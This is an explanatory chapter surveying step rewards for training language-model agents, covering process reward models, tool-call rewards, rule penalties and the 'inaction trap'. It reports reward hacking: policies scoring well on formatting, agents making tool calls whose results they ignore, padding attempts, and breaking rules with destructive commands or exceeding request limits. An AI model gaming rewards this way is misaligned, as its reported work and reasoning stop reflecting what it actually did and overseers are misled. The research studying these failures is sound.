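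### Unfamiliar formatting

A policy can produce steps unlike those in a PRM's training data without exploiting the PRM. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to guide seven language models. Each model proposed five versions of its next step, and the PRM's score determined which one to keep. This raised the accuracy of ordinary mathematics models by up to 70% in relative terms. It did not help reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and lowered their accuracy by up to 14%.

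Reinforcement learning alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because DeepSeekMath, one of the ordinary models, was also trained with it and was not harmed. The researchers suspect the style of the long chains of thought. To test this, they tried to predict the PRM's scores from its internal activations with a linear formula. For reasoning models, the formula explained more than 60% of the variation in scores at the PRM's second layer. For ordinary models, it explained almost none there and improved only in the second half of the network. Since early layers mostly handle surface properties of text, this suggests that the PRM scored the reasoning models on how their text looked.

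Dontsov and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can try to interpret. They found 50 features that were active mainly on text from reasoning models. Of these, 40 responded to formatting, such as spacing and unusual characters, and 10 to mathematical content. This is weaker evidence about the scores, because the researchers selected the features for telling the two kinds of text apart, and formatting may be the best way to do that. They also didn't test whether changing those features would change the scores.

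Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, did make such changes, as a way of correcting a PRM. In one of their examples, a PRM gave 0.973 to a step that required a number to be at least 5 and at most −5. They suspect that some features of style are more common in steps that annotators approved, so the PRM learned to reward the style. They labelled steps that were wrong but scored highly, and used sparse autoencoders to find the features that were most distinctive of them. The corrected score averages over the values $z$ that such a feature takes in the data as a whole:

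$$\hat R(x)=\sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y\mid x, z]\;P(z).$$

Here $Y$ is the PRM's score for step $x$ with the feature set to $z$. A step therefore gets no extra credit for containing more of the feature than usual.

When the corrected scores guided the search for solutions, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect on scores, so the method seems to find features that matter. But the correction lowered the scores of the problem steps by only about 0.04 on average, which would leave the impossible step above 0.9. Song and colleagues used the PRM to guide a fixed model, but a policy in training could learn to use other features that the correction doesn't cover.

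Rewarding an agent for how its written reasoning scores can also make that reasoning a less reliable sign of what the agent is doing.

### Using the PRM only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* limits the damage a PRM can do by using it only where a final-answer check gives GRPO nothing to learn from. If a group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, the method uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM. If every attempt is wrong, each step gets credit for its own PRM score and those of all later steps:

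$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k},$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in attempt $i$ and $S_i$ is the number of steps. The method then subtracts the group's mean credit and divides by its standard deviation.

The paper compares versions of the method on six mathematics benchmarks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and Qwen's PRM. Averaging the reported accuracies gives the following:

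| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final-answer checks (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Final-answer checks (Dr. GRPO, a corrected variant) | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores, always on | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| *VeriGate*'s step credit, always on | 21.7% |
| *VeriGate* | 27.8% |

Restricting when the PRM applies made by far the largest difference, turning the product of PRM scores from a very harmful reward into a slightly useful one. The paper's headline gain of about 20% is an average of relative improvements. In percentage points, the gain over GRPO is 3.0, of which 2.1 come from a single benchmark, AMC. The gain over Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, is 1.2 points. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, *VeriGate* averaged 43.6% and GRPO averaged 42.0%.

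The method uses the PRM only when every attempt at a problem fails, but before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems. These are the hardest problems for the model, and *VeriGate* reports that PRM scores match correctness much less well on harder sets of problems, so the method relies on the PRM where its scores are least trustworthy.

On such problems, the paper compared the policies using a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, that had played no part in their training.

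| Training reward | Score from Qwen's PRM | Score from Math-Shepherd | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of PRM scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| *VeriGate* | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The first policy scored highly only with the PRM it had trained on, which is a clear sign of reward hacking. *VeriGate*'s policy scored higher with the independent PRM but solved no more of the problems. The comparison supports the claim that the method reduces hacking, but it gives little evidence that the PRM helps a policy solve problems it previously always failed.

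The paper proves that if a trick raises or rescales every $c_{i,j}$ in a group by the same amount, the advantages stay the same. The proof doesn't cover a trick that adds 0.1 to every step score, because this adds $0.1\,(S_i-j+1)$ to the credit of step $j$, so longer attempts and earlier steps gain more. It also doesn't cover a trick that appears in only some of the attempts, which gives those attempts an advantage. Because credit is summed over later steps, an agent can still gain by padding its attempts when every attempt fails.

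### DeepSeek-R1 and later results

DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that introduced GRPO, gave up on PRMs for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its 2025 report gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates training. DeepSeek acknowledged that PRMs help to rank finished answers and guide a search, but judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

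The first reason applies less to agents, because their tool calls and turns are natural units. Later work largely supports the second, since Zhang and colleagues' results depended heavily on the source of the labels. It also supports the third, at least for policies that train on PRM scores alone. Every such run in Cheng and colleagues' experiments eventually failed. But hacking was much less of a problem in experiments that added final-answer checks or limited the PRM to certain cases, and Choudhury's repeated retraining produced a large gain.

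Xi and colleagues report the most encouraging results for agents. They used process reward models (PRMs) to guide a 3-billion-parameter model's search on WebShop, a simulated online shop. A wider search selects more strongly for high PRM scores, so a flawed PRM may start to lead to worse choices.

| PRM | Narrow search | Medium search | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 51.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
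| Chance of success | 50.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| Chance of success and progress | 61.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

The first two models improved and then declined, the pattern over-optimisation would produce, while Xi and colleagues' own model kept improving. They tested on only 100 WebShop tasks, so the declines of 2.0 and 4.5 points could be due to chance, but the gap of about 20 points in the wide search is too large to be.

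Xi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the 3-billion-parameter model on two other tasks: BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and TextCraft, a crafting game. Their PRM gave steadier and larger gains than the other learned reward models. However, both environments report whether the agent succeeded, and they didn't compare training with their PRM to training directly on that result. The experiment therefore doesn't settle DeepSeek's objection that a PRM adds too little to such a signal to justify the extra computation.

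## Rewards for tool calls and other signs of work

Some step rewards can be computed by a short program, without a learned model. The program can check whether an agent's output has the required format, whether a tool call is valid, whether the agent ran a search, or whether its answer cites a source. These checks rarely misjudge what they measure, but an agent can pass each of them without doing the work it is meant to indicate. For example, the agent can send a valid search query and ignore the results, or cite a page it didn't use. A judge that reads the transcript may also be misled, for instance by repeated test commands.

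The crudest failure is overproduction. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions with tools such as molecular-weight lookups. Each question came with a reference list of tool calls, about three on average. One version of the reward was recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments, and other calls were not penalized. Another version, F1, combined recall with precision, the share of the agent's calls that were on the list.

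| Reward | Calls per question | Calls to a tool already used | Recall of needed tools | Attempts that never reached an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18.33 | 49.6% | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| F1 | 3.06 | 1.1% | 90.0% | 0% |

When the reward measured only recall, the agent made nearly every call it needed but almost never answered the question. Adding precision to the reward fixed this, but the reward still ignored the final answer. Dariani and colleagues applied this F1 reward to three models that had already learned from worked examples, and all three got better at choosing tools. The share of correct answers rose by 2.5 to 3 percentage points for the two Qwen models but fell from 69.5% to 64.0% for the Llama model. The drop was only 11 of 200 questions, so chance may explain part of it.

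Open-ended research has no reference list of tool calls, so developers reward more general signs of work. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a search agent with a reward that summed five parts. The agent earned reward for a correct answer and for words in the answer that also appeared in the retrieved passages. It lost reward for extra calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. By training step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches with the right answer had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The passage-overlap score was about 88%, and the agent made roughly one query per question. An agent can get both results by running one search and copying a phrase from the passages it retrieves. The drop in accuracy is less certain than it looks, because Verma at first compared checkpoints on only about 36 questions per dataset.

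### Tool calls whose results don't matter

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes *tool-call hacking*, a failure that counting calls wouldn't catch. The agent earns high rewards through well-formed tool calls and correct answers, but its reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools return. Suppose a user asks which of two film directors was born first. The agent searches for both names and receives two biographies, but it gives the answer it already remembered and would have done so even if the biographies had said the opposite.

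The usual reward for such agents is

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}},$$

where the first term checks that the output and its tool calls are well formed and the second checks the final answer. Neither term depends on whether the agent read anything. Ma and colleagues limit the definition to retrieval tools, because the result of a calculation or a program usually goes straight into the answer, where an error is visible.

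They look for two signs of tool-call hacking. One is that the agent collapses onto a few tools. If a share $p_i$ of its calls goes to tool $i$, out of $K$ tools, they compute

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i,$$

which is 1 when the agent uses all its tools equally and 0 when it uses only one. They retrained DeepResearcher, an earlier web-research agent, with a larger set of tools and the usual reward. Its score fell as training went on. By the end, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and 3.2% opened a page in the browser. If the rest went to a single third tool, the score would be about 0.22. Since a web search returns only titles, addresses and short snippets, this agent rarely looked at a full page.

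However, a narrow choice of tools doesn't prove hacking, because an agent may read every snippet carefully and find that snippets are enough. An agent that picks tools at random and ignores the results would still score close to 1.

The other sign, which follows directly from the definition, is that changing the evidence doesn't change the reasoning or the answer. Ma and colleagues showed this by replacing the text of a tool's response with the single word "content". DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information and went on to its next check. Ma and colleagues present one such step and say the pattern was consistent, but they give no rate, so this sign is measured less well than the other even though it is more important.

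*FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only about half of the correct answers from agents that inspect images involved even one crop of the region in question. The tool reward for the model trained in *FaithEyes* is the share of its calls that run properly and produce a helpful image, so extra calls don't raise it. The same model, given a separate prompt, decides which images are helpful.

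When Wang and colleagues removed this scaling, average accuracy on perception tests fell only from 79.4% to 78.1%. But on the highest-resolution test, the share of correct, image-producing attempts with at least one helpful image fell from 53.1% to 9.8%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the change. The model that judged whether images were helpful was a larger one that had also helped write the worked examples for training, so it isn't fully independent.

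### How Proof-of-Use rewards the use of evidence

Ma and colleagues propose a defence that starts by having the agent record which tool results it relies on. Each item that a tool returns has a unique identifier. From its second step onwards, the agent must start its reasoning by stating whether the latest results were helpful and, if they were, list the identifiers of the items it is relying on.

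The *citation reward* for a step is

$$R^t_{\text{cite}} = \begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the statement is well formed, consistent and cites only real items,}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

"Consistent" means that the agent cites something if it found the results helpful and nothing if it didn't. The rewards are averaged over the steps, and an agent that answers without using a tool gets 0. An agent can very easily earn +1 without assessing the results, either by calling every result unhelpful and citing nothing or by calling every result helpful and citing the first item. This part of the reward is mainly useful for giving the other parts something to check.

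The *evidence test* alters what the tool returned and measures whether the agent's verdict changes. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent says "helpful" after the real response, and $q'$ the probability after the altered one. The reward is

$$R^t_{\text{pt}} = s_t\,(q' - q).$$

If the agent said "helpful", the test replaces the cited items with off-topic text and sets $s_t = -1$, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the agent said "unhelpful", the test replaces one item with invented text that is relevant to the question and sets $s_t = +1$, so a rise earns reward. In the main experiments, the test runs at one randomly chosen step per attempt.

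This is much harder to fake than a citation, because an agent that gives the same verdict whatever it reads earns no reward. But the agent doesn't have to reason or answer from the altered text after giving its verdict, so it could learn to recognise on-topic passages, label them correctly, and still answer from memory. The invented text also doesn't have to be true, so the test may encourage an agent to trust plausible falsehoods.

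For the *answer-support reward*, a separate language model scores, from 0 to 1, how well the cited evidence supports the final answer. An agent could still choose its answer from memory and then search for a page that agrees. The user would at least have a source to check, but the evidence wouldn't have influenced the answer. A wrong answer can also score well if the agent cites a page with the same mistake.

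For that reason, training gradually shifts from support to correctness. The answer reward is

$$R_a = \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\big(\kappa(\tau - \bar c)\big),$$

where $\bar c$ is a running average of the agent's accuracy, $\tau$ is a threshold, $\kappa$ sets how abrupt the change is, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. When accuracy is well below the threshold, nearly all the weight is on support. When it is well above, nearly all is on correctness.

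The shift is smaller than it sounds, because it happens inside one third of the total:

$$R = \tfrac13\,(R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{pt}} + R_a).$$

Suppose two attempts late in training both score 0.7 on the evidence test. One has perfect citations and a wrong answer. The other has a right answer but invalid citations in half its steps, which brings its citation reward to 0. Both earn about 0.57.

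Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, after a warm-up on worked examples from GPT-5. On seven sets of questions, a language-model judge marked 67.4% of its answers correct on average, compared with 60.2% for DeepResearcher with the same tools. Training had rewarded the agent for a similar judge's approval, so word overlap with the reference answers is a useful second measure. On that measure, the gap was 4.6 points. After the warm-up alone, the judge marked only 41.9% of answers correct, so the worked examples can't explain the result by themselves.

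Adding an irrelevant tool also hurt the trained agent less than it hurt DeepResearcher. On a set of biomedical questions, the trained agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. Training often collapsed when the answer-support term was removed from the reward. Testing the evidence at two steps per attempt instead of one gave steadier training and a better final result.

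These results are good evidence that the method produces a better research agent, but weaker evidence that it stops tool-call hacking, since they don't show how often an answer changes when the evidence changes. Researchers could measure this by giving the agent pages that support a different answer and recording how often it switches to that answer.

*TACO* (2026) has the agent answer once without the tool's output and once with it, then rewards the tool call with the difference in outcome reward. A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one gets positive credit, a misleading call gets negative credit, and a call that leaves a right answer unchanged gets none. The method scores calls that process images. In longer research tasks, it could undervalue a search that finds the first of two necessary facts, because the answer might not improve until the agent has both.

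### Useful steps that training discourages

Rewarding a useful step doesn't guarantee that training will make it more common. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, studied airline customer service, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and must leave the booking database in the right state. They set the step rewards by hand: 1.0 for a call that exactly matched a reference action, 0.5 to 0.99 for a partial match, 0.3 for any read-only lookup, and 0.1 for any other change to the database. Errors and duplicate calls received small penalties.

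| Training | Tasks completed, 4B model | Tasks completed, 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Outcome reward only | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Hand-set step rewards added | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Recalibrated step rewards | 66.7% | 69.5% |

Both models did worse after training with the hand-set rewards than before, and the larger one scored 14 points lower than the version trained on outcomes alone.

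The algorithm compares each turn's step reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same turn. Nearly every attempt starts by looking up the customer's bookings, so the rewards for lookups mostly cancel, leaving an average advantage of only 0.05. It then adds an advantage for the outcome, which was about −0.87 in failed attempts, so the total was negative. Training therefore made lookups less likely, even though they had a positive reward and the agent couldn't do its job without them.

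According to the paper's abstract, this misdirected credit caused the 14-point loss, but the paper's own breakdown attributes only 5% of the gap, or 0.7 points, to it. The breakdown attributes 70% to a lower learning rate in the run with step rewards and 25% to training effort on turns that didn't affect success. These shares are rough because none of the listed runs changes only the learning rate. Another run of the 30-billion-parameter model, with ordinary GRPO and no step rewards, also ended at 54%. The step rewards did misdirect credit for lookups, but there is little evidence that this caused much of the loss.

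To recalibrate the rewards, Modecrua and colleagues sorted the steps of 5,952 recorded attempts by type. For each type $c$, they calculated the correlation $\rho_c$ between its presence in an attempt and success. Their rule is

$$r_c = \begin{cases}\alpha\,\rho_c & \text{if } |\rho_c| > \delta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\delta$ is a cut-off. They then compute the advantages that these rewards would produce, check that each type of step moves in the intended direction, and repeat the process if one doesn't. Two or three rounds were enough.

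Lookups were about equally common in successful and failed attempts (50.1% and 50.0%), so the team cut their reward from 0.3 to zero. Database changes that matched no reference action were more common in failures, and their reward went from 0.1 to −0.1. The team also reduced the weight of the outcome advantage to 0.3 and discounted later rewards, so that a failure at the end had less effect on early turns.

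The recalibrated rewards beat outcome-only training by 2.1 points for the small model and 1.5 for the large one. With 50 test tasks and four trials of each, those gains are too small to be sure of. The method also relies on correlations, so it is open to causal Goodhart. If successful attempts tend to end with a confirmation message to the customer, the rule may reward the message, and an agent can send one without changing the booking. Recalibrating on new attempts would reveal this only after the agent had started doing it.

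Misdirected credit and exploitation can both lower performance, but they change the agent's behavior in opposite directions. An agent that exploits a reward for searching searches more, and its step reward rises while its work gets worse. With misdirected credit, the agent does less of what the developers tried to encourage. There is no loophole to close in that case, so the developers have to check the sign of the final advantage for each kind of step, which can be negative even when the reward is positive.

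Unnecessary tool calls can also come from a mistaken association. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents on task success, using prompts with cues that often appeared when a certain tool was needed but had nothing to do with that need. Cues paired with search later raised the number of search calls on mathematics problems by up to 39.2%. Cues paired with code had no such effect, apparently because the agents hadn't learned the code task well enough to associate anything with it. The extra searches earned no bonus, so heavy tool use alone doesn't show that an agent is exploiting a reward.

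### Rewarding tools only when the answer is right

A simpler defence is to give the tool reward only to attempts that succeed. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used this approach to train a judge that compares two long answers and can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before choosing the better one. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \operatorname{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})\,\lambda\,R_{\text{tool}},$$

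where $R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, and $R_{\text{tool}}$ rewards selecting the right tool. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a correct choice earns 1 without a search and up to 1.5 with one. A wrong choice earns nothing, however well the judge searched.

Hu and colleagues tried three changes to the tool reward. Without it, the judge stopped searching, wrote shorter responses and became less accurate. When the reward didn't depend on the final choice, the judge searched far too much, both in training and afterwards. Doubling the reward while still making it depend on the final choice made no significant difference (the two versions averaged 89.6% and 86.9%). The paper describes the changes in searching without giving counts, but both are what one would expect from the incentives.

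The condition stops the judge from earning reward for searches that accompany a wrong choice, but the judge can still earn it for a search that accompanies a right choice even if it ignores the results, which is the pattern in tool-call hacking. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so its average reward is 0.5 if it never searches and 0.75 if it runs a suitable search and ignores the results. Hu and colleagues don't claim to have eliminated reward hacking.

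Verma uses a smoother version. He multiplies the sum of the four behaviour terms by $f\,\sigma(f)$, where $f$ is the answer's word-overlap score, from 0 to 1. This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at $f = 0.5$ and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Multiplying by it worked better than the plain sum in his runs. But it also removes the penalties from completely wrong answers, so an agent that fails after twenty searches gets zero, just like one that fails after a single search. He warns that if almost every answer is wrong, the factor stays near zero and the agent can't learn anything from the behaviour rewards.

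A similar problem may explain why the condition failed in Wang and colleagues' image-agent experiments. When they gave the tool reward only for correct answers, up to 18% of the code the agent wrote during training didn't run, and the agent eventually avoided tools altogether. Working code gets no more reward than broken code when the answer is wrong, so the reward does little to teach the agent to write working code. By contrast, the judge trained by Hu and colleagues only had to write a search query, which a language model can do from the start.

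### Leaving out step rewards

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used no step rewards in *MUA-RL*. Their customer-service agents receive a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, with nothing for format, tool names or successful calls. The researchers argue that elaborate rewards discourage an agent from trying things out, and that an agent can't exploit the syntax of a tool call if that syntax earns no reward.

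The models were first trained on about 2,000 worked examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the 32-billion-parameter model's completion rate from 58.2% to 67.3% on retail tasks and from 31.1% to 45.4% on airline tasks. On telecom tasks, which weren't part of the reinforcement learning, the rate rose from 19.3% to 28.3%. The agents also made fewer calls to a calculator, a note-taking tool for reasoning and a tool that transfers the customer to a human, although there was no penalty for these calls.

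These results show that outcome rewards can be enough for this kind of work, but Zhao and colleagues didn't train a version with step rewards for comparison. The worked examples also helped. Without them, the same model reached 61.6% on retail and 41.0% on airline tasks. A weaker starting model might fail every attempt in a group and learn nothing from that group.

Outcome-only training also relies on a proxy. The original benchmark also required agents to tell customers certain facts, such as how many items were in stock. Zhao and colleagues dropped this requirement because it interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent can therefore earn full reward by updating the database correctly, even if it never answers the customer's question.

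Outcome-only rewards had different effects elsewhere. The judge trained by Hu and colleagues stopped searching, while Verma's search agent ran far too many searches before its training collapsed. Differences between the tasks could explain this. A customer-service agent can't change a booking without calling a tool, so the outcome check already requires tool use. A judge can guess correctly half the time without searching, and a search agent loses no reward for extra searches if only its answer is scored. A separate reward for tool use can therefore help most on tasks where an agent can pass the outcome check without tools, but on those tasks a correct answer is the weakest evidence that the agent used what it found.

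## Penalties for bad steps and credit for checked progress

A bonus for using tools can reward an agent even when the tools contributed nothing. Developers can instead subtract reward for steps that are always wrong, such as editing the visible tests. Li and Shi (2026) argue in *RLVP* that such penalties are the more reliable kind of step reward, because many environments can easily detect a forbidden action but can't verify that an agent is getting closer to its goal.

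The main example is an agent that phones companies on a customer's behalf. A short program can check whether the agent called outside business hours or skipped a bank's authentication, but not whether a conversation has brought a refund closer. An outcome reward doesn't enforce the rules on calling hours and authentication, since breaking them may produce more refunds.

A rule violation is visible at the step where it occurs, and later steps can't undo it. Whether a step counts as progress, however, depends on what happens afterwards. An edit to the right function is progress only if the agent goes on to finish the repair, so scoring the edit when it is made requires predicting whether the agent will finish.

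Penalties also have a maximum of zero, so an agent can't raise its total by repeating a step. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses penalty-only step checks for this reason, aiming to keep the step reward from becoming a source of hacking itself. But the minus sign alone doesn't make a difference. If a rule applies once per attempt, GRPO produces the same advantages whether developers take 0.1 from attempts that edit a test file or give 0.1 to attempts that don't, because subtracting the group's mean removes the constant 0.1 difference between the two schemes.

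### Two reward channels

Li and Shi keep the outcome reward and add a second channel for step rewards. At each step, a program checks the proposed action against the current state. If the action breaks a rule, its tokens get a penalty of $-\lambda$. If it meets an obligation, such as authenticating the customer before changing an account, its tokens get a credit of $+\beta$. Training normalises the two channels separately, then combines them. The penalty therefore lowers the probability of the action that broke the rule, while the outcome reward applies to the whole attempt. On a set of file-handling tasks, agents needed twice as many episodes to reach the same success rate when the researchers combined the step rewards into one total per attempt.

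To explain when a step signal helps, they consider a single total, $R = O + \beta\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the step term for an attempt. Its variance within a group is

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Var}(O) + \beta^2\operatorname{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\operatorname{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

If every attempt fails, the first and last terms are zero, so the agent can learn only from differences in $\Phi$. An example is four failed attempts at the bug, with $+1$ for testing an edit, $-1$ for changing a test file and $\beta = 0.1$.

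| Failed attempt | $\Phi$ | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests its edit | +1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Tests its edit and changes a test file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only reads files | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes a test file | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The variance of $\Phi$ is 0.5, so the variance of the total is 0.005, compared with zero for the outcome alone. The advantages would be the same if all four attempts had succeeded. A step penalty can therefore keep teaching an agent to follow rules after it has learned to solve its tasks.

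Developers can use the formula to predict whether a step term will change the policy, but not whether the change will improve it. For example, the 0.1 reward for each test run makes the policy worse.

### The inaction trap

If penalties are the only reward signal, an agent gets the highest possible total by doing nothing, because it then breaks no rules. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*. They tested it by training a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems from miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, using five step signals with three runs (seeds) each. When the only signal was a penalty for proof commands that caused an error, success fell to essentially zero in every run. With each of the three signals that had no penalty, the agent kept proving theorems. When a penalty was combined with credit for progress, success collapsed in two runs and reached 100% in the third.

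An outcome reward outweighs step penalties only if the agent succeeds often enough. Suppose success adds 1 to the reward and each violation subtracts 0.1. An agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts and breaks two rules per attempt averages −0.15, so it would do better by doing nothing. If it succeeded in 50% of attempts with the same number of violations, it would average 0.30. The risk that the agent learns to do nothing is therefore greatest early in training and on hard tasks, where success is rare and developers most need step-level rewards.

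Some reward designs penalize inaction. *RetroAgent* (2026), which trains an agent to plan chemical syntheses, gives −1.5 to an attempt that never makes a valid tool call and −1.0 to an ordinary failed search. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes deducting 0.1 when an agent quits before making a minimum number of tool calls. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) scores each attempt by the share of its tool calls that are valid, and gives zero if there are none. An agent can still satisfy all three designs by making a few pointless calls, so they rule out only near-total inaction.

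### Four design rules

Li and Shi recommend four rules for using penalties, each of which addresses a particular failure.

| Rule | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress | The agent avoids unproductive steps by taking no steps |
| Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act | The agent falls into the inaction trap |
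| Give credit for the permitted alternative to each penalised action | The agent learns slowly and unreliably what to do instead |
| Make sure the agent sometimes takes the permitted action early on, and that a program can recognise it | The credit never applies, or the agent exploits a learned judge |

Rewards can teach an agent to take the permitted action only if the agent tries it. In one experiment, file writes silently failed unless the agent first read an access-control file and requested access. The agent never did this by chance, so every method that relied on rewards alone scored zero. After a single scripted demonstration was added, the agent succeeded on every new task.

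In another experiment, the policy judged its own steps in place of the rule program. It caught every violation, and 94% of the violations it flagged were real. After training on those judgments, the agent committed 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 when the rule program did the judging. The researchers attribute the difference to the false positives. The evidence is weak because there were only three runs, and results varied widely between them. The rule program's success rate averaged 33% with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would produce.

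The third rule brings back positive step rewards, along with their risks. In a bug-fixing experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the agent received credit for running tests and making edits, and penalties for repeating failed commands or leaving edits untested. The agent ran tests more often, reaching 7.6 times per episode in one run and 12.9 in the other, but it fixed essentially no bugs. Li and Shi describe the change as better engineering discipline, though they acknowledge that some of it follows directly from giving credit for those actions. The penalised behaviours also became less common. With essentially no bugs fixed, it is hard to tell whether the extra testing reflects better engineering or only the reward for running tests.

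### Fewer violations at low success rates

In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents that Li and Shi trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. With the second channel, success stayed high and nearly all episodes were free of violations. This held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

They then tested a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where an agent runs real shell commands inside an isolated container. The penalties covered destructive commands, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. The figures are averages over five runs.

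| Measure | Outcome reward only | Penalties added |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The agent took about three times as many productive actions, so it didn't reduce its violations by becoming passive. The drop in violations is also much larger than the variation between runs. The drop in success, a fifth of the completed tasks, is within that variation, but the success rates are so low that the experiment can't rule out a substantial negative effect.

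Testing a model that rarely finishes a task also can't show what happens when a destructive shortcut would help it finish. A more capable agent would have more useful shortcuts available, and it might find harmful commands that the rules don't flag. Li and Shi describe testing a highly capable model as an important next step. They also haven't tested the method on live phone calls, which they designed it for.

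*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter agent on computing jobs that a small model can do. The agent had to complete them without exceeding its allowance of external requests. If it exceeded the allowance, it could do more genuine work and so get more reward. In the penalised version, any violation during the attempt reduced the reward by 1.

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Penalty added |
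|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with a larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three versions met the minimum goal in every attempt under the limit. When allowed more requests, the penalised agent used them and did nearly as much work as the agent trained on task reward alone, so it had learned more than a general reluctance to make requests.

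Shen also works out that the penalty must exceed the difference between the best reward available by breaking the rules and the best available by following them. If a violation raises the reward from 0.7 to 1.0, a penalty of 0.2 still leaves the violation with the higher total. A penalty of 0.3 makes the totals equal, so the negative covariance in the variance formula cancels the other two terms and the group provides no signal.

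### Open goals in a proof

Some environments can check a form of progress. Lean, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, verifies each proof command and lists the goals that remain. In one theorem used by Li and Shi, the number of open goals fell from three to two, then one, then zero, and each drop earned a credit of $+\beta$. They compared training with this reward to outcome-only training on algebra theorems, using five runs per configuration.

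| Model and optimiser | Reward | Iterations to 90% success | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, Muon | Credit for closing goals | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 4B, Muon | Outcome only | 7.0 | 1 of 5 |
| 30B, Muon | Credit for closing goals | 5.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30B, Muon | Outcome only | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30B, AdamW | Outcome only | 19.2 | 0 of 5 |

The averages exclude runs that diverged, so the 8.5 comes from only two runs. The credit made learning faster and more stable, but average final success was at least 97% in every configuration, so the credit had little room to raise it. The credit helped by providing a signal when every attempt failed. Outcome-only training had no signal in about 16 of 40 iterations, while training with the credit always had one. The five-run comparison is much better evidence than an earlier single-run comparison, which showed a 2.4-fold speed-up that reversed when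 the researchers repeated it.

The number of open goals is still a proxy for progress. *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks* (2019) explains that a proof by induction replaces one goal with two, a base case and an inductive case. The count rises even though the proof may be advancing. By Li and Shi's description, their reward gives credit for closing a goal but doesn't penalize opening one. Potential-based shaping would deduct reward when the count rose. Without that deduction, an agent could keep earning reward by opening and closing trivial side goals, much as the bicycle agent earned reward on every lap. The agents in this experiment still learned to prove nearly all the theorems. Longer training on theorems they couldn't prove would be a harder test of the reward.

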